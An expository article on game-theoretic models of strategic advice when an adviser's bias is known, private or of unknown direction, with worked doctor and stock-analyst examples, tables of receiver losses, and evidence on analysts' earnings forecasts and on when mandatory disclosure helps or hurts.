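# Strategic advice when the receiver does not know the adviser's bias

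## Advice under a known bias, and what changes when the bias is private

A patient asks a doctor how much treatment her illness needs. Some doctors are conservative and prescribe less than would be best for her, while others would have her spend more than the illness requires, and she cannot tell which kind hers is. If the doctor recommends expensive treatment, the illness may be serious, or the doctor may simply favour expensive treatment. Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) use this example in *Communicating Bias* to illustrate a problem that people also face when choosing a lawyer or a financial manager.

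Economists model such situations as games between a sender, who knows a fact that matters for a decision, and a receiver, who makes the decision without knowing that fact, called the state. The sender's bias is the gap between the action he wants and the action that is best for the receiver. Many advisory bodies require advisers to declare their motives, as Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) note in *Anonymous Accountability*. It is less clear whether this improves the advice, because an adviser may choose his words differently once his motive is public. This section starts with the case in which the receiver knows the bias exactly.

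### The Crawford–Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model that most later work builds on, usually called the Crawford–Sobel model. In its most common version, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends one message to the receiver, who then chooses an action a. The receiver loses (a − θ)², so she wants the action to equal the state. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so he wants the action to be higher by b, and both know b. In the patient's case, 0 might stand for no treatment and 1 for the most intensive treatment available. A doctor with a bias of 0.1 would then always prefer treatment that is a tenth of the scale more intensive than is best for the patient.

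Like the patient, such a doctor still wants more treatment when the illness is worse, and this overlap makes communication possible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, points out that if the sender wants the same one of two actions in every state, no equilibrium conveys any information.

The message is cheap talk, meaning that it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, binds nobody and cannot be checked. The sender can send any message in any state. When information is verifiable, by contrast, the facts limit which messages the sender can send. For example, a doctor can withhold a laboratory result but cannot forge one.

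In an equilibrium, neither party gains by changing only its own strategy, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule. With squared losses, the receiver's best reply to a message is the average state among the cases in which the sender sends it. There is always a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them and chooses 0.5. The sender cannot gain by making his messages informative while the receiver ignores them, and she has no reason to use messages that contain no information about the state.

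Full revelation fails for any positive bias. Suppose the receiver took every report at face value. A sender with a bias of 0.1 who saw a state of 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the action he wanted. The receiver could discount his reports, as decision makers partially did in an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh when they knew that the expert favoured the recommended option. But a sender who expects her to subtract 0.1 will add 0.2, and he can offset any other fixed discount in the same way.

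The argument depends on a continuous scale, where the sender can always exaggerate slightly. In Wolitzky's example, the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the bias is 3/16. A sender in state 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the action then misses his ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. With a much smaller bias, the same lie would move the action further from his ideal than an honest report would, so he would tell the truth.

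Only deliberately vague communication remains possible. Sobel and Crawford showed that the sender in effect divides the scale into intervals and reports only which interval contains the state, an arrangement called a partition equilibrium. The receiver responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and replaced it, but the theorem stands.

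Each interval must be longer than the one below it. At the boundary between two neighbours, the sender must find the two resulting actions equally good, or he would move the boundary. His ideal action there is b above the boundary, and it must be halfway between the two intervals' midpoints. The upper midpoint is therefore 2b further from the boundary than the lower one, so the upper interval is 4b longer. In the doctor's case, the message "serious" must cover so wide a range, and lead to so much treatment, that even a doctor who likes treatment would not want to send it about a mild illness.

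This rule limits how much the sender can say. If the first interval has length ℓ, the lengths of N intervals add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), and the total must be 1. The first interval has a positive length only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). Two intervals thus require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12 and four a bias below 1/24. At 1/4 and above, only babbling remains. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the value of advice in this model, which as a loss to the receiver is

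loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is her loss with N equal intervals. The second is the extra loss from the intervals being unequal, and it grows with the square of the bias. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026), which puts language models in the sender's place, calculates the largest possible N for biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The table adds three more biases and the losses calculated from the formula.

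| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | full revelation | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 |

### A worked case: a bias of 0.1

In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) work out the equilibrium for b = 0.1. Three intervals are impossible because, even if the first had almost no length, the other two would need lengths of at least 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. With two intervals, the boundary falls at 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 when the sender reports that the state is below 0.3, and 0.65 when he reports that it is above 0.3. A sender at the boundary wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions, so he gains nothing by shading his report.

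The receiver's loss is 37/1200, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 without communication, so one coarse message from a biased adviser removes more than 60% of the loss. Most of the remaining loss occurs when the adviser says "high", which covers 70% of the scale.

The sender's bias hurts him too. His expected loss in any equilibrium is the receiver's loss plus b², for a total of about 0.041 here. If he could commit to telling the exact truth, he would lose only 0.01. He would make that commitment before learning the state, but cheap talk gives him no way to bind himself, and once he has seen the state he gains by exaggerating.

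The two-interval equilibrium is not the only one at this bias, since babbling is always an equilibrium too. In general there is one equilibrium for each number of intervals from one up to the maximum. Both parties expect to do better with more intervals, so Sobel and Crawford concentrated on the finest equilibrium, the one with the most. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, add that if people use higher messages for higher states and keep adjusting their behaviour to one another, they learn to play the finest equilibrium. That is a reasonable case for expecting it, though Jain and Roy concede that the definition of equilibrium does not rule out babbling.

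### When only the sender knows the bias

A bias is private when the sender knows it and the receiver knows only how likely each possible bias is. This differs from a conflict that neither party can yet measure. Jain and Roy study a regional manager and a headquarters whose disagreement about capacity depends on future demand, which neither knows yet. In that setting, the manager speaks as if the bias were its expected value, and the game is the Crawford–Sobel game again. The patient is in a worse position because only the doctor knows what he wants.

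The receiver can be uncertain about the sender's bias in several ways. She may not know whether the sender is aligned, with a bias of zero, or misaligned, as with a stock analyst who may be honest or may be promoting the stock. According to the summary by Blume and colleagues, Morgan and Stocken found equilibria for this case in which the aligned type reveals the state exactly when it is low enough.

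The receiver may instead know which way the sender leans but not how far. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, models experts who are either moderately or extremely biased, and only the experts know which. A client in this position knows that a recommendation is inflated but not by how much.

Or the receiver may know the size of the bias but not its direction. In Lukyanov and Salakhov's model, each member of an expert panel is equally likely to lean towards either of two conclusions, perhaps because of a funder or an employer. Discounting the advice then doesn't help, because the receiver does not know whether to adjust it up or down. Real advisers can combine these forms. For example, the doctor at the start might lean either way by an unknown amount.

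In all of them, a message gives information about the sender as well as the state. Suppose the patient thinks it equally likely that her doctor is aligned or has a bias of 0.1. He can say "mild" or "serious", and she initially responds with actions of 0.15 and 0.65, as she would if she knew he was biased. The biased doctor says "serious" when the state is 0.3 or higher. The aligned doctor says it when the state is 0.4 or higher, since 0.4 is halfway between the two actions. "Serious" is slightly more likely to come from the biased doctor, so hearing it should raise her probability that he is biased from 50% to about 54%, while hearing "mild" should lower it to about 43%.

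Averaging over both kinds of doctor, she should now choose about 0.18 after "mild" and 0.67 after "serious". Both doctors then have reason to raise their boundaries, and she adjusts again. The process settles with the aligned doctor switching from "mild" to "serious" at about 0.45 and the biased doctor at about 0.35.

When her doctor is biased, she loses about 0.027, less than the 0.031 she would lose if she knew his bias, because the two ranges he distinguishes are closer to equal when the bias is hidden. When her doctor is aligned, she loses about 0.022, whereas she would lose nothing if she knew he was aligned. Hiding the bias therefore makes the biased doctor more informative and the aligned doctor less so. Here she is worse off overall, with an average loss of about 0.025, against 0.015 if she always knew the bias. But this is only one equilibrium with two messages, and the equilibria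 that Morgan and Stocken found let an aligned sender say more.

Doubt about an adviser can improve his advice, and Blume and colleagues found a similar effect from doubt about the message itself. In their model, a message occasionally goes astray and the receiver gets a random one in its place. With a bias of 0.1 and an error rate of 1 in 126, these errors make an equilibrium with three intervals possible, and the receiver's loss falls slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Because a low message might be an error, she responds to it with a somewhat higher action than she otherwise would. That is closer to what an upward-biased sender wants, so he has less reason to exaggerate.

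### What mandatory disclosure means

In these models, mandatory disclosure means that the receiver learns the sender's true bias before he advises her, and he knows that she has learned it. He cannot refuse to disclose, misstate the bias or give only a general warning that conflicts may exist. They then play the Crawford–Sobel game with that bias, so her expected loss under mandatory disclosure is the average of the losses in the table, weighted by the probability of each bias. She loses 0.031 whether the bias is 0.1 upward or 0.1 downward, because a downward bias only mirrors the intervals.

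The alternative to mandatory disclosure is nondisclosure, under which the receiver can learn about the bias only through cheap talk. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that nondisclosure is often better for both parties.

When disclosure is voluntary, the sender decides whether to reveal his bias, and what he says about it may itself be cheap talk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues model a single adviser, with either a low or a high bias, who describes that bias before he learns the state. Leaving aside the case in which the receiver ignores all later advice, they found no pure-strategy equilibrium (one without randomisation) in which he tells the truth about his bias. The highly biased adviser wants to pass for the less biased one. The receiver could reward him for admitting his bias by listening in finer detail afterwards, but any reward large enough to keep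 him honest would tempt the less biased adviser to claim a high bias too. A model of mandatory disclosure therefore assumes that somebody can establish the bias and report it truthfully, which may be the hardest part in practice.

The timing of disclosure also matters when there are several advisers. Lukyanov and Salakhov have an auditor publish information about the experts' biases only after the experts have finalized their reports. Readers can still use this information to interpret the reports, but experts can't tailor their reports to the mix of biases among their colleagues, as they could if it were published earlier.

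Multiple equilibria remain a problem when the bias is private. Comparing babbling under one disclosure rule with an informative equilibrium under the other would reflect the choice of equilibrium more than the effect of disclosure. The usual comparison is between the best equilibrium under each rule, and it can be assumed unless another is stated.

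## A stock analyst who may be honest or may be promoting the stock

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and rate their shares as, for example, "buy" or "hold". Their employers often hope to earn fees from the same companies, for instance by arranging a share issue, so some analysts have reason to promote a stock whatever they think of it. *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts* (Blanes i Vidal, 2003) cites Henry Blodget, who publicly rated shares of the internet company Excite@Home a long-term buy but privately called them "such a piece of crap". Investors could not tell his real opinion from the rating, because an analyst who sincerely liked the shares would have published the same one. Regulators later fined Blodget $4 million and barred him from the securities industry for life.

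Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, asked what investors can learn from analysts' reports. In their model, the state θ is the true value of the stock, the action a is the investor's valuation after reading the report, and she does not know whether the analyst is aligned or misaligned. A misaligned analyst gains from a higher valuation but loses from misleading her, since poor advice hurts his reputation. Blanes i Vidal, who assumes the same motives, writes this payoff as 2ba − (a − θ)². It is highest at a = θ + b, so the misaligned analyst has the same aims as a Crawford–Sobel sender with an upward bias of b.

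### Why any suspicion rules out full revelation

Morgan and Stocken found that any uncertainty about the analyst's incentives makes full revelation impossible. This holds even if the investor is 99% sure that her analyst is aligned and so has no wish to exaggerate.

Suppose the aligned analyst reported every value exactly, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the investor believed every report. A misaligned analyst who wanted the highest possible valuation would then always report 1. Aligned analysts would almost never report 1, because a value of exactly 1 is very rare. An investor who heard "1" should therefore conclude that the analyst was misaligned and his report uninformative, and value the stock at 0.5. The misaligned analyst would then do better with a slightly lower report, such as 0.98, until the investor learned to distrust that one too. He keeps switching to whichever report produces the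 highest valuation, which lowers the valuation that report produces. This continues until all the reports near the top produce the same valuation, so the aligned analyst can no longer tell the investor that a stock is worth 0.98 rather than 0.95.

A small suspicion only affects a small part of the scale, but it always affects the top.

### A worked example

Let the stock's value be uniform between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the analyst is misaligned. To keep the algebra short, suppose a misaligned analyst wants the highest valuation regardless of the true value. *Analyst Reputation, Communication, and Information Acquisition* (Meng, 2015) and *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* (Thordal-Le Quement) also use these two types.

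In one equilibrium, the aligned analyst reports the exact value when it is below some cutoff x and otherwise says "good". The misaligned analyst always says "good". The investor believes any exact report below x. When she hears "good", she estimates the value as the average across all the cases in which she would hear it.

That average has to equal x. If it were clearly higher, an aligned analyst who saw a value just above x would report a value just below x, which is nearly right, because saying "good" would make the investor overshoot. If it were lower than x, the misaligned analyst would report a value just below x instead of saying "good".

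Two groups of analysts say "good", and the average equals x when their pulls on it balance. An aligned analyst says it with probability (1 − p)(1 − x), and the value is then (1 − x)/2 above x on average. A misaligned analyst says it with probability p, and since he says it whatever the value is, the average in his case is 1/2, which is x − 1/2 below x. Setting the two pulls equal and doubling both sides gives

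(1 − p)(1 − x)² = p(2x − 1).

The solution between 0 and 1 is x = 1/(1 + √p).

Neither type gains by deviating. The misaligned analyst says "good" and gets x, the highest valuation any message can produce. An aligned analyst who sees a value below x gets exactly the valuation he wants. One who sees a higher value would like the investor to value the stock above x, but x is the closest he can get. A more enthusiastic message would not help him, because the misaligned analyst would use it too.

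When the investor considers both types equally likely, x is about 0.59. When she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the analyst is misaligned, x is about 0.76, so an aligned analyst cannot describe news in the top quarter of the scale. Small doubts have such a large effect because of the square root in the formula. Cutting the suspicion tenfold, from 10% to 1%, only shrinks the part of the scale that the aligned analyst cannot describe from 24% to 9%.

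| Probability that the analyst is misaligned | Cutoff x | Investor's loss, bias private | Investor's loss, bias disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.079 | 0.075 |

With an aligned analyst, the investor's loss is (1 − x)³/3, because she errs only when the value is above x. With a misaligned analyst, it is 1/12 + (x − 1/2)², where 1/12 is what she would lose with no advice and (x − 1/2)² is the extra loss from choosing x instead of the average value, 1/2. At p = 1/2, these losses are about 0.024 and 0.091, which average 0.057.

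Under mandatory disclosure, an investor who learns that her analyst is aligned can believe everything he reports and loses nothing. If she learns that he is misaligned, she ignores him and loses 1/12. At p = 1/2 her average loss is about 0.042, roughly a quarter less than when the bias is private.

No other equilibrium under nondisclosure is better for the investor, so this comparison stands. In any equilibrium, the misaligned analyst induces the highest valuation available, and the aligned analyst cannot induce a higher one. At best, the aligned analyst reveals everything below that ceiling. The ceiling that then minimises the investor's loss satisfies the same equation as x.

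Disclosure helps here because the misaligned analyst gives the investor no useful information whether or not she knows his motive. She ignores him if she knows it, and he calls every stock "good" if she doesn't. Hiding his motive only makes her discount the aligned analyst's good news and overvalue the stocks that the misaligned analyst promotes. The misaligned analyst benefits from her doubt because he can raise her estimate from 0.5 to x. *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2018) reports an experiment in which biased experts likewise lied more when the decision maker was unsure whether they were biased.

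Disclosure helps the investor most, in relative terms, when misaligned analysts are rare. At p = 0.1, the investor loses more than twice as much without disclosure as with it, and this ratio approaches four as p falls towards zero. But both losses are small when p is near zero, so a costly disclosure system might not be worth having.

### Why investors believe bad news

In the example, the investor fully believes any report below x, because a misaligned analyst would never send one. Morgan and Stocken's general result is that, under certain conditions, an aligned analyst can credibly convey unfavourable information but never favourable information. Favourable reports still have an effect. At p = 1/2, the word "good" raises the valuation from 0.5 to 0.59, but the investor reacts in the same way whether the aligned analyst has seen a value of 0.6 or 0.95.

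Meng's model shows the asymmetry in an even simpler setting. A company is in either a good or a bad state, with equal probability, and the analyst sees an imperfect signal of the state. In the last period, when he no longer has a reputation to protect, an aligned analyst reports his signal truthfully and a misaligned one always reports "high". A low report therefore proves that the analyst is aligned, but the investor has to discount a high report more heavily the more she suspects that he is misaligned.

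By Bayes' rule, an investor who thinks the two types equally likely moves her estimate three times as far after a low report as after a high one. In general the ratio is (1 + p)/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the analyst is misaligned, and it does not depend on how accurate the analyst's signal is. High reports are more common because every misaligned analyst sends them, so each one moves her estimate less. An investor who believes that most analysts are honest and some are not can therefore be expected to react weakly to good news, even if she is not unusually pessimistic.

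### Moderate bias and the origin of ratings

Few analysts would want the highest valuation for a stock they knew to be worthless, since they also lose something when their advice proves wrong. The equilibrium above still holds if the misaligned analyst has a more limited bias b, as long as b is at least x. He then wants a valuation of at least x even for a worthless stock, so he says "good" about every stock. At p = 1/2, this condition holds for every bias above 0.59.

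When the bias is smaller, the misaligned analyst begins to distinguish between stocks. Morgan and Stocken found that ranking systems with a few categories, like those brokerages commonly use, then arise as equilibria without anybody imposing them. They also found a limit on credible bad news, which Blanes i Vidal summarises. The aligned analyst can reveal a stock's value only if it exceeds the lowest possible value by less than the misaligned analyst's bias. Above that point, a misaligned analyst might have sent the same report.

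When the bias is 0.25 and the two types are equally likely, one equilibrium has exact reports for the worst stocks and two ratings for the rest, which could be called "hold" and "buy".

| Report | When an aligned analyst sends it | When a misaligned analyst sends it | Investor's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | Value below 0.22 | Never | The value reported |
| "Hold" | Value from 0.22 to 0.43 | Value below 0.18 | 0.22 |
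| "Buy" | Value above 0.43 | Value above 0.18 | 0.64 |

The investor treats "hold" as bad news and values the stock at 0.22. Aligned analysts say "hold" for stocks worth about 0.32 on average, but misaligned analysts say it for the worst stocks, and the investor can't tell which type is speaking. An aligned analyst says "buy" for more than half of stocks, and a misaligned analyst does so for more than four fifths.

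In this case disclosure makes the investor worse off. Her average loss is about 0.037 when the bias is private. With disclosure she loses nothing if the analyst is aligned, but only babbling is possible if his bias is known to be 0.25, so her average loss is again 0.042. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, credit Morgan and Stocken with the general point that revealing an expert's bias can hurt communication when the size of the bias is uncertain.

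The reason is how the misaligned analyst rates poor stocks. Suppose he sees a value of 0.1 and wants the investor to value the stock at 0.35. She values it at 0.22 if he says "hold" and 0.64 if he says "buy", so he prefers "hold", and she learns that the stock may be poor. If she knew that he was misaligned and he used the two ratings in the same way, she would lower these valuations to about 0.09 and 0.59. "Buy" would then bring her valuation closer to the one he wanted, so he would use it for the poor stock as well. Because aligned analysts also say "hold", the rating lowers her valuation less, and the misaligned analyst is more willing to use it. Li and Madarasz find the same effect, in which hiding the bias lets the more biased type communicate more precisely.

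Whether disclosure helps depends on what the misaligned analyst would say if his motive stayed hidden. If he always wants the highest valuation, he says nothing useful, so disclosure only helps. At a bias of 0.25, he provides useful information only because the investor is unsure of his motive, information that disclosure would remove. The doctor with a possible bias of 0.1 falls in between. If an aligned doctor can also report the mildest illnesses exactly, and both kinds of doctor use a few more categories for more serious illnesses, the patient's loss under a private bias can fall in equilibrium from 0.025 to about 0.016, close to the 0.015 under disclosure. Most of the apparent benefit of disclosure in that example came from restricting the doctor to two words.

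There is some evidence that misaligned analysts do most of their harm with their highest rating. Wang compared recommendations by affiliated analysts, whose employers underwrite the company's shares, with those by unaffiliated analysts, and found that the two sets differed only in the "strong buy" category. Affiliated analysts' recommendations also did worse where the underlying uncertainty was greater.

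### When there is no worst possible news

In Morgan and Stocken's equilibrium, the aligned analyst's credible reports all lie near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 1. Blanes i Vidal objects that this makes the equilibrium hard to apply to earnings, which can fall below expectations by any amount. If there is no lowest state, there is no range of values that the aligned analyst can reveal.

He therefore changed two assumptions. In the new model, the analyst's news is the difference between the earnings he privately expects and the market consensus, and it follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The honest analyst always reports the truth instead of choosing his words strategically, perhaps because of a code of ethics or a fear of being caught. The biased analyst still wants the investor to act as if the news were b better than it is.

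The investor can take a report literally, or she can assume that the analyst is biased and undo the exaggeration. Her best response is an average of the two readings, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose that half of all analysts are biased and that they exaggerate by one standard deviation. A report two standard deviations above consensus is then either true or an exaggeration of news that is only one above. News that is one above is much more common, so she gives the literal reading a weight of only 18%. If the report is one standard deviation below consensus, she gives the literal reading 82%, because the alternative is news two below, which is rare.

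A strategic analyst anticipates this. The better his news, the less the investor believes him, and the more he has to exaggerate to get the reaction he wants. She knows this and discounts good reports even more heavily. In the equilibrium that Blanes i Vidal studies, the investor's reaction therefore rises with the report, but by less and less as the report gets more optimistic, and beyond a certain point it stops rising. She also reacts less when she is more suspicious of the analyst to begin with.

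In both models, the investor cannot distinguish among the best reports, but the models differ on bad news. Morgan and Stocken's investor believes the worst reports completely, while Blanes i Vidal's investor always allows for some exaggeration, because that model has no lowest state and a biased analyst could have sent even a very pessimistic report when the truth was worse. One weakness of Blanes i Vidal's model is that its equilibrium does not exist for every combination of bias, suspicion and spread of news. He believes the results would be qualitatively the same if an aligned analyst chose his words strategically, but he does not prove it.

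### A test on earnings forecasts

Blanes i Vidal tested these predictions on 1,178,425 forecasts of quarterly earnings, which 7,274 analysts at 526 brokerage houses made about 7,236 companies between 1993 and 2001. He measured how far each forecast departed from the most recent consensus. He then compared this difference with the company's actual earnings, to see how informative the forecast was, and with the change in the share price that day, minus the change in the overall market, to see how much investors believed it.

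When a share trades at $40 and the consensus forecast is earnings of 40 cents per share, a forecast 10 cents above the consensus is very optimistic, near the 90th percentile. Earnings were on average only 1.3 cents above the consensus after such forecasts, but 13.6 cents below it after forecasts that were 10 cents below the consensus.

The share price rose by 0.15% on average after the optimistic forecast and fell by 0.7%, almost five times as much, after the pessimistic one. The pessimistic forecast also changed expected earnings about 6.5 times as much as the optimistic one, measured from what a forecast equal to the consensus would imply. Investors thus seem to have discounted good news by roughly the right amount.

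He measured suspicion by how often each analyst's earlier forecasts for the same company had been too high, giving more weight to recent ones. He then divided the forecasts into five groups.

| Forecast 10 cents above consensus | Earnings relative to consensus | Share price that day |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts with the least optimistic records | 6.8 cents higher | +0.27% |
| Analysts with the most optimistic records | 2 cents lower | +0.02% |

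Good news from analysts in the most optimistic group contained almost no information, and investors barely reacted to it. Bad news moved the price by the same amount whatever the analyst's record. The reaction to bad news helps rule out the simpler explanation that investors ignored analysts who made large errors, because they should then have ignored those analysts' bad news too.

Blanes i Vidal found that the price reaction flattened as forecasts became more optimistic, and the flattening remained statistically significant when he controlled for the previous day's price movement and for differences between analysts. This shape also counts against some other explanations. If every analyst were sincerely too optimistic by the same amount, investors would subtract a constant and react equally strongly to good and bad news. If only some analysts were too optimistic, and they did not exaggerate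 strategically, the discount would never exceed their fixed optimism, and the reaction would become steeper again for very good news. If investors were naive, they would take every forecast at face value, even if biased analysts were exploiting them, and the reaction would not flatten.

After pessimistic forecasts, earnings fell by slightly more than the forecasts implied, which the model does not predict. Extreme observations also account for part of the measured price reaction. With a method less sensitive to them, the estimated effect of a forecast on the price fell from 0.58 to 0.19, though it remained significant. The test covers the market as a whole, where large institutions do most of the trading, so some small investors may still have taken optimistic forecasts at face value.

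The investors' scepticism does not solve the problem either. They avoid overpaying on average, but an analyst with genuine good news still cannot convince them of it. Blanes i Vidal sees this loss of information as a reason for public intervention even when nobody is fooled.

The source of an analyst's bias determines what a disclosure rule should cover. In April 2003, American regulators required large brokerage houses to separate research more strictly from investment banking, on the theory that banking fees corrupted the research. Blanes i Vidal found that records of excessive optimism were more common at smaller brokerage houses, most of which have no investment bank, and for larger companies that many analysts follow. He suggests that analysts flatter managers to keep their access to them, and that analysts at small houses have less bargaining power. He calls this evidence preliminary,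 and the price reactions did not support it. But if he is right, an investor who knew only about analysts' banking ties could wrongly conclude that an analyst without any was unbiased, and believe his good news.

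## An expert who may lean either way, and why mandatory disclosure can hurt

An investor who distrusts an analyst knows which way he would mislead her, but a patient with an unfamiliar doctor may not. In *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, Li (2003) studied an expert who knows the state perfectly but whose bias may point either way, and found that disclosing the bias never benefits the decision maker or the expert. The later paper by Li and Madarasz covers more combinations of biases, including two that point the same way, and there the effect of disclosure depends on the sizes of the biases.

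### A doctor with a bias of 0.1 in an unknown direction

Suppose the doctor is equally likely to want 0.1 more or 0.1 less treatment than is best for the patient. The patient follows his recommendation exactly if it is between 0.1 and 0.9. If he recommends less than 0.1, she chooses 0.1, and if he recommends more than 0.9, she chooses 0.9.

The doctor can then usually get the treatment he wants by asking for it. In state 0.5, a doctor who leans upward recommends 0.6 and one who leans downward recommends 0.4. Neither has reason to exaggerate, because exaggerating would move the treatment away from his ideal.

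The patient is also right to follow him. A recommendation of 0.6 comes either from an upward-leaning doctor who saw 0.5 or from a downward-leaning doctor who saw 0.7. The two cases are equally likely, so her best estimate is 0.6. At the top of the scale, an upward-leaning doctor recommends 0.9 whenever the state is above 0.8, because that is the most he can get. Those states average 0.9, so she is right to choose it.

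Her error is therefore exactly b, the size of the bias, except over a stretch of length 2b at one end of the scale, where it is smaller. Her loss is

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

For b = 0.1, this is about 0.009. Under mandatory disclosure she loses 0.031, about three and a half times as much. The doctor's loss is about 0.003 when his bias is private and 0.041 when she knows it, so both prefer nondisclosure.

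Disclosure does harm here because it gives the patient a reason to correct the doctor's advice. If she knew that he leaned upward, she would discount his recommendations and he would exaggerate to compensate, leaving only the two coarse messages of the Crawford–Sobel model. When she does not know which way he leans, the two possible corrections cancel, so she makes none.

The patient cannot do better in any other equilibrium without disclosure. Jain and Roy show that if she knew the expert's upward bias b and could bind herself in advance to a rule for using his advice, her best rule would let him choose any action up to a cap of 1 − b. Her loss would be b² − 4b³/3, the same as above. In any equilibrium with a private bias, the expert in effect chooses from a menu of the actions that his messages can produce. If the patient knew his bias and could bind herself, she could offer him that same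 menu, so no such equilibrium can give her a smaller loss than the cap does. She therefore does as well without knowing the direction of the bias as she would if she knew it and could bind herself to a rule.

Another remedy for a known bias is a neutral mediator, who hears the expert and recommends an action that the receiver is free to reject. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) showed, according to Jain and Roy, that the best possible mediator reduces the receiver's loss to b(1 − b)/3. The table compares this loss with those under the other arrangements.

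| Size of the bias | Bias disclosed | Bias disclosed, best mediator | Direction private, equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The last column rises with the size of the bias, which fits Li's finding that the decision maker is better off when the bias is smaller. At a bias of 0.3, disclosure ends all communication, but a receiver who does not know the direction still avoids about a third of the loss she would suffer without advice. At 0.5, advice does not reduce her loss in either case.

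### Why the mean bias matters

The doctor's case is an example of a more general rule, which also covers unequal odds and biases in the same direction. Suppose the expert can send N messages, which lead the receiver to choose the actions y₁ < y₂ < … < y_N. As in the Crawford–Sobel model, he switches from one message to the next at the state where his ideal action is halfway between the two resulting actions. For an expert with bias bᵢ, the cutoff between messages k and k + 1 is therefore

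(y_k + y_{k+1})/2 − bᵢ.

The cutoffs for different kinds of expert differ only by a constant shift. If one expert's bias is 0.2 higher than another's, all his cutoffs are 0.2 lower.

For any message between the lowest and the highest, the two kinds of expert use intervals of the same length, so the receiver learns nothing about which kind sent it. Her best action is the average of the two intervals' midpoints, weighted by the probability of each kind. This equals the midpoint between two neighbouring cutoffs, after each cutoff is averaged across the two kinds with the same weights.

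The boundary argument from the Crawford–Sobel model applies to these averaged cutoffs, with the mean bias b̄ in place of b. The point b̄ above each averaged cutoff must be halfway between the midpoints of the gaps on either side of that cutoff, so each gap is 4b̄ longer than the one below it. The receiver's uncertainty about the bias does not affect this rule in the middle of the scale.

It does affect the two end intervals. An expert with a lower bias uses the lowest message over a wider range of states than one with a higher bias, so the message is more likely to come from him, and the states in his range are also higher on average. If the averaged length of the lowest interval is ℓ and the variance of the bias is σ², the receiver responds to the lowest message with

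ℓ/2 + σ²/(2ℓ)

instead of the midpoint, ℓ/2. Her response to the highest message is lower than the midpoint for the same reason. Uncertainty thus pulls her reactions to extreme messages towards the middle. In the rule for the gaps, this amounts to using ℓ − σ²/ℓ in place of the length of each end interval.

The rule holds only if every kind of expert uses every message. If the most biased expert never sends the lowest message, a receiver who gets it can rule out that expert, and the averages no longer apply.

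When the biases are +b and −b with equal odds, the mean is zero and the variance is b², so the middle intervals all have the same length. Since they don't have to grow, any number of them can fit on the scale as long as b is below 1/2. As their number increases, the middle intervals shrink towards zero and each end interval shrinks towards an averaged length of b. The receiver's behaviour then approaches that of the patient who follows her doctor's exact recommendation.

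Most of the benefit comes from the first few messages. With b = 0.1, the receiver loses 0.026 with two messages, 0.016 with three, 0.012 with four and 0.009 with ten. Even with two messages, she does better than under disclosure. In that case, the patient responds to "mild" with 0.26 and to "serious" with 0.74. An upward-leaning doctor switches to "serious" at 0.4 and a downward-leaning one at 0.6, whereas they would switch at 0.3 and 0.7 if she knew their biases. Each doctor's two categories are closer to equal in size when she is unsure of the bias, so each doctor tells her more.

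Li found that all equilibria are partitions of the kind Sobel and Crawford described, with one exception. When states are uniform, losses are squared and the doctor is equally likely to lean either way, there is also an equilibrium in which the doctor can make precise recommendations. Partitions can come arbitrarily close to this equilibrium, so the exception makes no practical difference.

### Unequal odds

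If most doctors lean upward, the mean bias is positive, so the intervals have to grow and only a limited number fit. The table shows this for a bias of 0.1. The losses are for the equilibrium with the most messages that both kinds of doctor use.

| Chance that the doctor leans upward | Mean bias | Messages | Patient's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | no limit | 0.009 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 5 | 0.013 |
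| 75% | 0.05 | 4 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |

With disclosure, the patient's loss is 0.031 in every row. Nondisclosure is better for her whenever she has any doubt about the direction of the bias, and it helps most when she has no idea. Li likewise found that the decision maker gains when the distribution of biases is more balanced.

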